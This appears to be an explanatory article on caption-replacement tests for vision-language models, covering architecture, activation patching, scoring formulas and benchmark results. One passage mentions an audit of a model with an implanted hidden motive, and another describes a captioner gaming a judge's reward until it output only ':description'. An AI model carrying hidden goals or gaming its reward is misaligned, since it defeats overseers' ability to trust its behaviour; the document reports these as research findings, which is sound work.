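# Replacing images with captions to test whether vision-language models rely on text-like representations

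## What is exchanged when a caption stands in for an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images, which an encoder turns into vectors the language model can process. Given a photo of three cups on a table and the question "How many cups are there?", a working VLM answers "Three". A researcher can learn little from that answer alone about how the model reached it. The model may have turned the picture into something like the sentence "there are three cups" early on and worked from that, much as a text-only language model would, or it may have kept the picture in some other form until close to the last step.

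Some experiments test whether vision-language models rely on text-like representations by replacing an image with words, or with vectors that a model has computed from words. The researcher asks the same question before and after the swap and checks whether the answer changes. An answer that stays the same is called a preserved answer. What the swap exchanges depends on how the model represents an image.

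### From photo to answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, splits a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects the two. The encoder typically starts by cutting the photo into a grid of equal squares, or patches. A photo H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares P pixels on a side, gives

N = HW / P²

patches, in the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026). LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023 that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, has an encoder with 14-pixel patches, so a photo of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. Each cup probably covers dozens of them. No single patch contains the number three.

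The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of roughly a thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from others, in any direction across the photo. The resulting vectors no longer describe only their own patches, so the vector for the rim of one cup may carry something about the other two. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) caution that, in their own experiments, deleting some of the vectors after the encoder may not fully delete what those patches showed.

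Next comes the projection, a small network (sometimes a single matrix) that maps each encoder vector to the length the language model works with. The question takes a different route. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the combined input as

x = [p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n]

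The language model receives a sequence containing m projected image vectors, the p's, and n token vectors, or embeddings, the e's. The p's occupy what are called the image positions. LLaVA-1.5 has one image position for each patch, while the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projection that merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. Each e must be a row of the embedding table, but a p can be any vector in the same space. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that image vectors do not align well with word embeddings when they enter the language model.

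From here on, the language model applies the same layers to both kinds of vector. Each layer updates every position in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, a feed-forward network then transforms the result, and each step adds its output to the vector already there. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. In the language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the question follows the image, as it usually does, the activations at the image positions therefore depend only on the image, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. For the photo of the cups, these activations are the same whether the user then asks how many cups there are or what color the cups are.

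The model therefore has to pick out what is relevant to the question later on. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into data positions (the image, or a text that plays the same role), query positions (the question) and the last position, where the model produces its answer. At the last position, a final step called the unembedding converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. "Three" gets the highest score, so the model prints it.

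### Models that keep the image outside the sequence

The dominant VLM design places image vectors in the input sequence, as *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) notes. An older alternative, cross-attention, has come back into use, mostly for video. A cross-attention model has no image positions. It keeps the image vectors outside the sequence, and the text positions attend to them at certain layers. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example with 48 layers, where every fourth layer (12 in all) has access to the image and the other 36 process only text. Each video frame adds only a placeholder and a few timestamp tokens to the sequence.

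At one of the layers with access, in the simplified notation of Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, the text activations h become

h + tanh(α) · CA(h, Z, Z)

where Z stands for the projected image vectors, CA for the cross-attention operation, and α for a learned number that starts at zero, so that at the start of training the language model behaves as if there were no image. Nothing updates the image vectors themselves from layer to layer. In a model with image positions, by contrast, the vector over a cup's rim passes through every layer just as the word "cups" does, and the model has many chances to reshape it into something closer to language.

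Some designs mix the two approaches. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL as having image positions but also adding features from intermediate encoder layers to the activations in the first three layers of the language model. This technique is called DeepStack. In the original DeepStack, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), a square photo supplies 576 vectors at the input and four times as many, from finer crops, at later layers. An experimenter who overwrites only the input vectors of such a model leaves most of the image's vectors untouched.

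So the same intervention needs different tools in different models. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers four VLM families and needed a model-specific adapter for each. Most of the experiments discussed below use models with image positions, which are an obvious place to put the replacement.

### Copying one activation between runs

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another run and measuring the change in output. The run that supplies the activations is the donor run and the run that receives them is the recipient run. (The literature also says "source" and "target", or "clean" and "corrupt".)

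Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a text-only example in *PatchLens*. Their recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The donor prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. They copy one vector, the activation at "Tower" after layer 20, from the donor run into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model outputs "Paris".

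In the cups example, the donor run could use the photo of three cups and the recipient run a photo of the same table with five. We then copy the activation at the last position from a middle layer of the donor run into the recipient run. If the recipient's answer changes from "Five" to "Three", that one vector contained enough information to determine the count, at least in this setting. If the answer doesn't change, either the count was represented elsewhere at that layer or the vector was too small a part of its representation.

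The two photos should differ in the number of cups and in as little else as possible. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from existing datasets, for instance a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. Earlier work on images had used random noise to corrupt one of the two runs. A noisy input is unlike anything the model normally processes, so conclusions drawn from it can be artifacts. In their comparison, noise revealed effects only in the last feed-forward layers, while the matched pairs also revealed effects in the middle ones.

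The direction of copying also affects what the experiment shows, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Copying activations from an intact run into a damaged one shows which are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying damaged activations into an intact run shows which intact activations are necessary to keep it. A representation can meet one condition without the other. For example, if the model carries the count in two places, each copy may be sufficient without being necessary.

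### Two ways to put words in the image's place

Caption replacement, the simpler form of the test, changes only the prompt, putting a text description where the image was. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) uses two conditions, the image followed by the question and a description followed by the same question. For the cups, the second prompt might read "Three white cups stand on a wooden table. How many cups are there?" Nikankin and colleagues use a similar test in their counting task, where the model has to count one kind of object from either a picture of assorted objects or a list of their names.

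Replacing the image with a caption changes much of the model's computation. The image encoder and the projection are no longer used, and about ten ordinary word embeddings replace the embeddings at the 576 image positions. The question is worded the same, but the activations at its words change because they now draw on the caption instead of the image. The two runs otherwise share only the language model's weights and, if the caption leads to the same answer, the output.

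The other form makes the exchange inside the network. The recipient run gets the photo and the question as usual. At some layer, the experimenter overwrites the image positions with text-derived activations, meaning activations computed while a model reads text, and lets the remaining layers run. The prompt keeps its layout, with the question still following a block of image positions, and only the content of that block changes.

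In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a very simple version of this in video models. They found the image positions whose patches lay entirely inside the box around an object, such as a towel, and replaced the vector at each one with the embedding of the word "towel" before the first layer. They left all other vectors unchanged. In the photo of the cups, this method would put the embedding of "cup" at three separate clumps of positions. This would identify the objects without giving their number, although the model could still count the three clumps.

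Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, intervened deeper in the network and copied activations from a different model. Some VLMs, which they call adapter models, begin as a text-only language model to which developers later attach a vision encoder, while native models train on images from the start. An adapter model's original language model often still exists, so the team could run it on a question that named a landmark, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, and save the outputs of its early feed-forward layers at the name. They then copied these outputs into the VLM while it processed a photo of the same landmark. This transferred the output of only one component of each layer, rather than the full activation. They also had to search for a place to put it, since no position in the VLM's sequence corresponds to the words "Perito Moreno Glacier".

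Replacing an image with a caption generally means choosing how to fill the image's positions, since a caption may have only ten tokens for 576 positions. A layer that normally receives image vectors may also respond oddly to anything else. And if the experimenter intervenes at layer 15, the question's positions have already had 14 layers in which to draw on the real photo.

### Three claims a preserved answer might support

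Suppose the model outputs "Three" after either kind of swap. A researcher might want to draw at least three conclusions, each stronger than the last.

1. The caption claim: the caption holds enough information to answer the question.
2. The later-layers claim: the layers after the swap can produce the answer from text-derived activations.
3. The text-like claim: the model's own intermediate states, the ones it computes from the image when nobody intervenes, are text-like.

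Whether a caption contains enough information to answer a question can be checked without examining a VLM's internals. For example, "Three white cups stand on a wooden table" is enough to tell how many cups there are, but not whether any of them has a chipped handle. *Read Before You Use* (2026) measures this separately. It replaced 245 stored images, each of which had been enough to answer a question, with model-written captions and rated whether the captions were still enough. With GPT-4o-mini as the captioner, 60.8% were, and with Qwen3-VL-4B, 67.3% were.

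The claim about later layers concerns what those layers can do with unusual input. It comes up mainly in the second form of the test, where the experimenter inserts text-derived activations at a specific layer.

The text-like claim is about the ordinary run, in which the model receives the photo. A text-like intermediate is an internal state that the model computes from an image but that has the content and form of a state computed from words, and later layers use it as they would use a state computed from words. In the cups example, the model would form a state between the encoder and the answer much like the one it would have after reading "three cups", and later layers would get the count from that state.

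The idea that vision-language models rely on text-like representations is plausible even before any image is swapped for a caption. Krojer and colleagues trained nine VLMs by updating only a three-layer projection while the encoder and language model stayed frozen, and the resulting models could still describe images. A language model never trained on images can evidently make some use of image vectors after a fairly shallow conversion. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) asks whether those vectors already carry language-like concepts when they enter the language model or need many layers of processing first. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* describes the language model as partly translating them, since by the output layer the words closest to an image position's activation often fit the corresponding image patch, although the model was not directly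 trained to produce this match.

Much interpretability work depends on how text-like a model's image representations are, because many of its tools report activations as words. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, it gives nothing useful for the image positions over a plate in the early layers, but gives "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Newer tools recover words where the logit lens finds none. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) first passes the activations through attention heads that the model uses to read printed text, and can then identify objects from earlier layers. Krojer and colleagues compare each activation with a large store of activations from real sentences. A judge model rated 68% of image positions interpretable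 with this method, averaged over 15 VLMs, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

Other tools produce whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer free-form questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) use one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic has used them in safety audits of Claude models before release. In a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Anthropic warns that the descriptions are sometimes wrong and can include invented details.

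Even a correct description of what a model represents may not show what it uses. Lincroft and colleagues separate the two, and the logit lens only addresses the first. For example, a tool might report "cup" and "three" at the image positions. If the text-like claim is true of this model, the later layers work from that content in that form, and an auditor who reads the words has read what the model uses. If the claim is false, the words may be accurate and still miss the computation. The later layers could be counting the locations of three rims, in a form that matches no word in the vocabulary, and the tool would report the same words.

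## How is a caption replacement test run and scored?

A researcher running a caption replacement test has to choose the questions, the caption, the model that reads it and a way of scoring the answers. Each choice can greatly change the result.

### Choosing the questions

A model can guess the answers to some questions without seeing the image, such as what color the banana in a photo is. If its answer to such a question stays the same when a caption replaces the image, that shows very little. Researchers therefore measure a no-image baseline, which is the model's accuracy when it gets the question with neither image nor caption. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline for eight open VLMs on nine benchmarks. They asked each question with no image, with a blank white image and with random noise, and for most purposes averaged the three accuracies.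 The white and noise images fill the image positions, so the prompt has the same layout as in an ordinary run.

Other teams remove guessable questions beforehand. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept a question only if a small VLM answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a text-only model try each question ten times, with the options reshuffled each time, and discarded the question if the model did noticeably better than chance. Repeated tries make the filter stricter, because a question that a model can answer correctly 60% of the time from the wording alone would stay in the test 40% of the time if the model tried it only once.

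Asking every question in every condition and sorting them afterwards is safer than keeping only the questions that the VLM got right from the image, even though only those correct answers can be lost. If the model samples its answers, some of the correct ones were lucky, and a few would change on a second run with the same image. That selection would also exclude every question that the model gets wrong from the image but right from the caption.

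### Writing the caption

The caption can come from a person, the VLM under study or another model. A person may mention things the VLM would never have detected in the image. The VLM's own caption contains only what the model put into words, including its mistakes. A caption from another model contains that model's mistakes instead.

Fu and colleagues used the same captions for all eight VLMs. InternVL3-14B generated them and was also one of the eight, so it was tested on its own captions. In one synthetic scene, a small yellow cube was mostly hidden behind another shape, and the caption said the yellow object appeared "cylindrical or rounded". The VLM answered "a cube" from the image and "a cylinder" from the caption. The captioning error caused the wrong answer, which is therefore not evidence of how the VLM represents cubes.

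Better captioners reduce this problem. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gave one text-only model captions from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters). The text-only model answered over 75% of the questions correctly with captions from the two largest.

The researcher also has to decide whether to give the captioner the question. Without it, the caption may omit the detail the question asks about, such as the number of cups on a table. But a captioner given the question may put the answer in the caption, so the reader only has to copy it. The prompt in *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) includes the question but tells the captioner not to answer it and to describe everything relevant. This hardly helps with counting questions, because a description of everything relevant would include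 the count.

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, compares the two kinds of caption. The same small VLM writes both, and the same text-only model reads them. On OCR-BenchV2, which tests reading text in images, showing the captioner the question raised the score from 34.5 to 50. On MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of expert-level problems, the score fell from 34 to 29, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the drop may be noise.

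Longer captions help up to a point. Yang, Liu and colleagues asked models for a very short caption, a detailed description and a very long one, which averaged 21, 317 and 471 words. The detailed description brought an average gain of 33.8% over the short caption, and the longest added only a further 0.35%. A test with one-sentence captions may therefore mostly measure how much information fits in a sentence. A fourth prompt, which listed the topics to cover, did worse than the plain request for a long caption, apparently because models filled in the list like a form instead of describing the image.

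### Who reads the caption

The VLM under study reads the caption in a same-model test, while another language model reads it in a separate-reader test. That other model is sometimes called a blind reader, as in *See First, Answer Later* (2026).

A test with a separate reader can support only the caption claim, that the caption holds enough information to answer the question, because the VLM's own language model never has to work from the caption, even if the VLM wrote it. The result also depends on how much the reader already knows. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, the reader scored 46.2% on the benchmark MMMU with no image or caption, and 55.4% with captions. The small VLM that wrote the captions scored 48.3% when it answered from the images directly. The reader was a stronger model that almost matched the VLM without an image or caption, so the gap between 55.4% and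 48.3% doesn't show that captions work better than images.

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared four candidate readers before choosing one. One of their criteria was that the reader should decline to answer when a caption didn't help, so they added the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to every question except the yes/no ones. Given no caption, the reader they chose picked this option 92.6% of the time. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, and the added option scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four ordinary options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that random guessing earns on average. A reader that declined every such question would therefore score 0.30 without answering any correctly, so these scores can't be used as accuracies in the formulas below.

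A same-model test keeps the language model's weights and knowledge fixed, so a good result can't be due to a stronger model reading the caption. If the answer stays the same, the VLM can reach it from words. That alone doesn't show that the VLM relies on text-like representations when given the image, since it may process the image differently.

Both versions also serve as training rewards. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) uses the same-model version. The VLM sees the image and the question and writes a description. It then gets the question and the description without the image, and is rewarded if it answers correctly. This reward doesn't prevent the description from containing the answer. Because the training also teaches the VLM to describe images and answer questions from its own descriptions, it may do unusually well on a caption replacement test, and its result might not apply to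 other VLMs.

Xing and colleagues use the separate-reader version to train a captioner. They also tried rewarding captions by a judge model's ratings. One judge gave short captions higher ratings, and training collapsed until the captioner produced only the string ":description". Another rated long captions higher, and the captioner added irrelevant material. Rewarding captions by the reader's accuracy worked much better. Training a captioner with 3 billion parameters this way raised a fixed reader's average score on eleven benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, the same score it got with captions from a model with 72 billion. Training may have improved the small model's vision as well as its writing, but the size of the gain suggests that ordinary captions leave out a good deal that the captioner could have included, which can also cause a low score on a caption replacement test.

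The follow-up, *CapRL++* (2026) by Yang, Xing and colleagues, extends the method to video and adds a reward for staying under a length limit. Without this reward, captions kept growing to cover more possible questions, and over 30% of them were cut off for length during training.

### Turning accuracies into scores

Recovery is the share of the accuracy gained from the image, over the no-image baseline, that the caption restores:

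recovery = (caption accuracy − baseline) / (image accuracy − baseline)

A recovery of 1 means the model is as accurate with the caption as with the image, and 0 means it is only as accurate with the caption as with the question alone. The value can fall outside this range, for example when the model is more accurate with the caption than with the image.

Fu and colleagues define two other ratios, both relative to image accuracy:

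Caption Substitution = (image accuracy − caption accuracy) / image accuracy

Visual Dependence = (image accuracy − no-image accuracy) / image accuracy

A high Caption Substitution score means that the caption is a poor substitute for the image, so the name is a little misleading. Visual Dependence is the fraction of accuracy lost when the image is removed. On RefCOCO, where the model has to describe a marked region of a photo, average accuracy was 73.5% with the image and 1.6% without it, so Visual Dependence is (73.5 − 1.6) / 73.5, or 97.8%.

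Here is an invented example. A VLM gets 1,000 questions. It answers 800 correctly with the image, 400 with neither image nor caption, and 720 with the caption. Then:

- recovery = (720 − 400) / (800 − 400) = 0.8
- Caption Substitution = (800 − 720) / 800 = 0.10
- Visual Dependence = (800 − 400) / 800 = 0.5

If recovery uses the plain no-image accuracy as its baseline, the three are related by

recovery = 1 − Caption Substitution / Visual Dependence

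which here gives 1 − 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.8. The formula shows why Caption Substitution can't be read alone. Suppose the model had answered 700 questions correctly with no image, instead of 400. Caption Substitution would still be 0.10, which looks good, but recovery would be only 0.2, because the image added 100 correct answers and the caption added 20.

The third score, Modality Differential, compares the two inputs on each question. The gain from an input is its accuracy on that question minus the baseline, which is the average of the three runs without a real image. Then:

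Modality Differential = (image gain − caption gain) / (|image gain| + |caption gain|)

Fu and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the image contributes and the caption fails to replace it. However, when each answer is either right or wrong, the baseline b cancels out. If only the image gives the right answer, the image gain is 1 − b and the caption gain is −b, so the score is 1 / 1 = 1 whatever b is. If only the caption gives the right answer, the score is −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the score is 0 (or 0/0, which we can count as 0). The average over all questions is then image accuracy minus caption accuracy, 0.08 in the invented example, and it does not measure how well the model does without the image.

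Visual Dependence also depends on the order of averaging. On MMMU, averaging the accuracies of the eight VLMs and then taking the ratio gives 8.3%, while taking each VLM's ratio and then averaging the ratios gives 5.4%.

### Comparing answers one by one

All of these scores, including the averaged Modality Differential, follow from a few accuracy totals. The totals leave open whether the VLM got the same questions right both times. Suppose that in the invented example 640 questions were right both with the image and with the caption:

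| | Right with caption | Wrong with caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with image | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrong with image | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The caption run lost 160 of the 800 correct answers, a fifth of them, and gained 80 new ones. The totals only show the net loss of 80. They would be the same if as many as 720 questions or as few as 520 had been right both times, so the share of correct answers that survive could be anywhere from 65% to 90%. (In the example it is 80%, which matches the recovery of 0.8 only by coincidence.)

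Large differences of this kind do occur. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave models the same problems as text, as an image of that text and as a mixture of the two. They measured

same-answer rate = questions with the same answer in every format / all questions

On a set of simultaneous equations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 48.0% right from text, 48.7% from images and 46.0% from a mixture of the two. It gave the same answer in all three formats on only 24.7% of the questions, although it could transcribe the images without error. Accuracy alone would therefore understate the effect of format. The researchers also report how many of the questions solved in at least one format were not solved in all of them. In the invented two-format example, this is 240 out of 880, or 27%.

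Even the 640 shared successes may be less impressive than they look. If the two runs were unrelated, a model with accuracies of 80% and 72% would still get 0.8 × 0.72 = 57.6% of the questions right both times, which is 576. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares the errors of vision models with those of people, corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

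The two answers count as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. In the example, observed agreement is (640 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.76, and expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.632. Kappa is therefore about 0.35. A kappa of 0 would mean that the model is equally likely to answer correctly with the caption whether or not it answers correctly with the image.

Kappa doesn't reflect which wrong answers the model gave, and those can be informative. Two different computations can both produce "three" because there are three cups. If the model answers "four" from both the photo and a correct caption, a coincidence is less likely. Suppose each question in the example has four options, and the model picked among the three wrong ones at random and independently in each run. It would then give the same wrong answer twice on about 40 of the 120 questions it got wrong in both runs. If the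 real number were 100, the cause would have to be something common to both runs. That could be a shared way of processing the content, but it could also be the wording of the question, which is the same in both runs.

Comparing the answers with those from the no-image run helps separate these cases. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* orders its inputs from no image, through extracted text and captions, to a tool-using system, and credits each question to the first that produces a correct answer. On MMMU, 46.2% of questions are credited to the no-image run and only 9.2% to the ordinary caption. Each further input gives another chance to guess correctly, so some of the later credit is probably luck.

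Some answers also change when nothing relevant in the input has changed. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of ordinary text questions. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on one benchmark stayed the same, but its chance of answering correctly moved by 4.3 percentage points on the average question, up on some and down on others. The worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. These figures exclude random variation, which the researchers estimated by asking each unchanged question 20 times. A caption replacement test needs a similar control. If 5% of the correct answers change when the researcher repeats the run with the image, not all of a 20% loss with the caption can be attributed to the replacement.

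### Floors, judges and option order

Recovery ratios are unreliable when accuracy is close to zero. The VLMs that Fu and colleagues tested averaged under 10% with the image on three of the nine benchmarks. On one of them, RealWorldQA, they scored 5.5% with the image and 6.1% without it. If a caption lowered accuracy further, to 4.9%, the formula would give a recovery of (4.9 − 6.1) / (5.5 − 6.1) = 2, which would wrongly suggest that the caption helped twice as much as the image. Recovery is only meaningful when the image clearly improves accuracy, and it should always be reported with the raw accuracies. Low accuracy also makes agreement less informative, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong with the image has few correct answers to lose when a caption replaces it.

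Exact matching fails on free-form answers that contain long explanations, so Fu and colleagues used a language model as judge. A second judge agreed with it on about 97% of a sample. Disagreement of 3% would be 30 answers in the invented example, where the net difference between image and caption is 80. Random errors of that size are tolerable, but errors that favor one condition are more serious. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test in which one judge checked the same 12,000 answers twice for unsupported claims of visual evidence, once with the images and once with captions in their place. It flagged 162 answers only when it had the captions and 93 only when it had the images. The effect on the overall rates was under one percentage point, but the judge flagged more answers with captions for all four versions of the model. A judge that receives only the question,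 the correct answer and the VLM's answer avoids this problem.

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, but models often favor certain positions in the list of options. If a VLM tends to choose option A when it is unsure, and the options are in the same order in both runs, it will give the same answer twice regardless of the image or the caption. A wrong answer repeated for this reason could be mistaken for an informative one. The remedy is to shuffle the options separately for each run and compare the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that more accurate models change their answers less when the options move, but a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model may choose the same wrong option every time.

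Yang, Xing and colleagues tested how much repeated shuffling matters when the test serves as a reward. To score a caption, they draw N questions about the image at random, shuffle the options each time and average the reader's results. They trained captioners with different values of N and evaluated the captions on standard benchmarks. Going from N = 1 to N = 8 raised the average score from 47.3 to 48.3 for images and from 43.9 to 45.7 for video. For video, N = 2 already reached 45.7. They attribute the poor results at N = 1 to the reader's preference for certain option positions. That is plausible, but a larger N also bases each caption's score on more questions, which would make the reward less noisy even if the reader had no such preference. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of shuffles while keeping the questions fixed.

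## How often do answers survive when a model gets a caption instead of the image?

On several popular benchmarks, a VLM does about as well with a caption as with the image. On others, mostly those about charts, partly hidden shapes or small details, it does much worse. But nearly all published results are accuracy totals, so the exact share of answers that survive is usually unknown.

### Early caption pipelines, 2021 and 2022

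The early results came from language models that couldn't take images. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) tested a method called PICa, which gave GPT-3 a machine-written caption and a list of tags for each photo, along with up to 16 worked examples per prompt. On OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge (for example, the year of the first train, asked about a photo of a train), PICa scored 48.0%, compared with 39.4% for the best system trained on the benchmark itself. GPT-3 still scored 30.1% with no description of the photo, so the caption and tags added about 18 points.

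PICa did less well on VQAv2, where more of the questions are about details of the photo. It scored 56.1%, against 73.8% for a trained model that used image features. Using five human-written captions per photo raised the score only to 59.7%. In one case, the caption described a man on a snowboard in midair without mentioning his jacket, and GPT-3 said the jacket was black when it was red. In another, the caption didn't mention the color of the bedroom walls, and GPT-3 said they were white, which happened to be right.

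People also do badly with captions on this benchmark. Yang, Gan and colleagues quote human accuracies of 40.8% from the question alone, 57.5% with a caption and 83.3% with the image. That is a recovery of (57.5 − 40.8) / (83.3 − 40.8), or 0.39. People understand captions easily, so most of the loss must come from information the captions omit.

*From Images to Textual Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced Img2LLM, which captions a photo and then turns the captions into practice questions with answers. With a text-only model of 175 billion parameters, it scored 61.9% on VQAv2, compared with 56.3% for Flamingo, a VLM with 80 billion parameters. On OK-VQA, Flamingo scored higher, with 50.6% to Img2LLM's 45.6%.

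Their comparison of prompts is more useful today than the comparison with Flamingo. With a smaller text-only model, captions alone gave 46.1% on VQAv2, while practice questions generated from captions of the same photo gave 57.9%. Practice questions from other images still gave 52.9%, so much of the gain came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. A model can therefore score low on captions because the prompt didn't make the task clear, even if the caption contained the answer.

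Newer models need less help of this kind, but the prompt still matters. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had a text-only model with 14 billion parameters answer yes/no questions from captions. It got 64.8% right with a neutral instruction and 67.1% when the prompt told it to imagine seeing the scene. Random guessing would get 50%, so the instruction accounts for 2.3 of the 17.1 percentage points the model scored above chance.

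### The same VLM with an image and with a caption

PICa and Img2LLM compared different models, so their results don't show how many of a VLM's own correct answers would survive. Fu and colleagues came closer in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, which tested 72 pairs of a VLM and a benchmark. In about a third of them, the VLM did at least as well with captions as with images.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 24 of the 72 pairs come from the three benchmarks with near-zero accuracies, where a tie shows very little. The table gives average accuracies across the eight VLMs in percent, with those three benchmarks at the bottom.

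| Benchmark | Example task | With image | No image | Caption compared with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | Count the headsets in a photo | 78.6 | 9.5 | About equal |
| InfoVQA | Find a fact in an infographic | 66.0 | 16.9 | About equal |
| SPARKLE-Basic | Find the shortest distance between labeled points | 56.5 | 20.9 | Slightly better |
| MMMU | Solve an accounting problem from a table | 46.5 | 42.7 | Slightly better |
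| CLEVR | Count the cubes and cylinders in a synthetic scene | 88.8 | 38.2 | Worse |
| RefCOCO | Describe the region inside a red box | 73.5 | 1.6 | Unclear |
| WorldVQA | Name a dog's breed | 7.2 | 0.8 | About equal |
| SPARKLE-TSP | Find the shortest route past every object | 7.2 | 4.8 | Worse |
| RealWorldQA | Pick the smallest of three objects | 5.5 | 6.1 | Worse |

The CountBench results are the best evidence that captions can replace images. The VLMs could hardly answer its questions without the image, so the captions must have supplied nearly all the information. On MMMU, by contrast, the image added less than four points on average, so the caption had little to restore.

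The RealWorldQA results can't be used. Someone guessing which of three objects is smallest would be right far more than 5.5% of the time, so something probably went wrong with the answer format or the scoring.

The results for RefCOCO contradict each other. Based on Caption Substitution, Fu and colleagues list it among the benchmarks where captions are a poor substitute for images, but based on Modality Differential, they list it among those where the two are interchangeable. Both scores depend on the gap between image accuracy and caption accuracy, so at an image accuracy of 73.5% they should be either both small or both large. A large drop in accuracy seems more likely, since a caption of the whole photo would have to say which part was in the red box.

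In the CLEVR scene with the half-hidden yellow cube, the caption also included a warning that the object's exact shape was difficult to identify, but the VLM answered "a cylinder" without qualification. Mistakes like this matter on CLEVR because one wrong shape also changes the answer to any question that counts cubes or cylinders.

### Differences between model families

Averaged over all nine benchmarks, the Qwen3-VL models lost the most when captions replaced images. The Modality Differential was 0.10 for the two larger models, a loss of about ten percentage points, and 0.07 for the smallest. For the five InternVL models, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.05. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's family matters more than its size. That fits the difference between Qwen and InternVL, but InternVL3-14B and InternVL3.5-14B both scored 0.03, so the two generations of InternVL aren't clearly separate.

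The captions may partly explain this pattern. An InternVL model wrote all of them, and its wording or choice of details may be easier for other InternVL models to use. Repeating the test with captions from a Qwen model would show whether the difference between the families persists.

For MMMU, the published ratios are detailed enough to work out each model's accuracy without an image and with a caption, and from these its recovery:

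| Model | With image | No image | With caption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.8 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2 | 44.3 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.0 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 0.74 |
| InternVL3-1B | 34.4 | 32.5 | 33.7 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4 | 49.0 | 53.1 | 0.49 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3 | 35.2 | 39.6 | Not meaningful |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6 | 49.7 | 57.9 | Not meaningful |
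| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 45.3 | 47.6 | 57.2 | Not meaningful |

On MMMU, all three InternVL3.5 models did worse with the image than without it, so recovery isn't meaningful for them. They scored 9 to 12 points higher with the caption than with the image, which is why the MMMU average is higher with captions. The other five models were all less accurate with the caption than with the image.

InternVL3-14B had the lowest recovery of those five, even though the captions were its own. The image improved its accuracy by about 8 points, and the captions restored about half of that gain. The model evidently extracted information from the images that was missing from its captions, which were short and written without access to the question.

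Even these figures don't determine how many answers survived. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of originally correct answers that survived could be between 17% and 95%, though it is probably much closer to 95%.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) reports smaller losses when each model writes its own description. Four VLMs described each image without knowing the question, then answered from the description alone. Their average losses across benchmarks ranged from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Across all models and benchmarks, a line fitted to accuracy with the description against accuracy with the image had a slope above 0.90 and an R² of 0.97, meaning one accuracy predicted 97% of the variation in the other.

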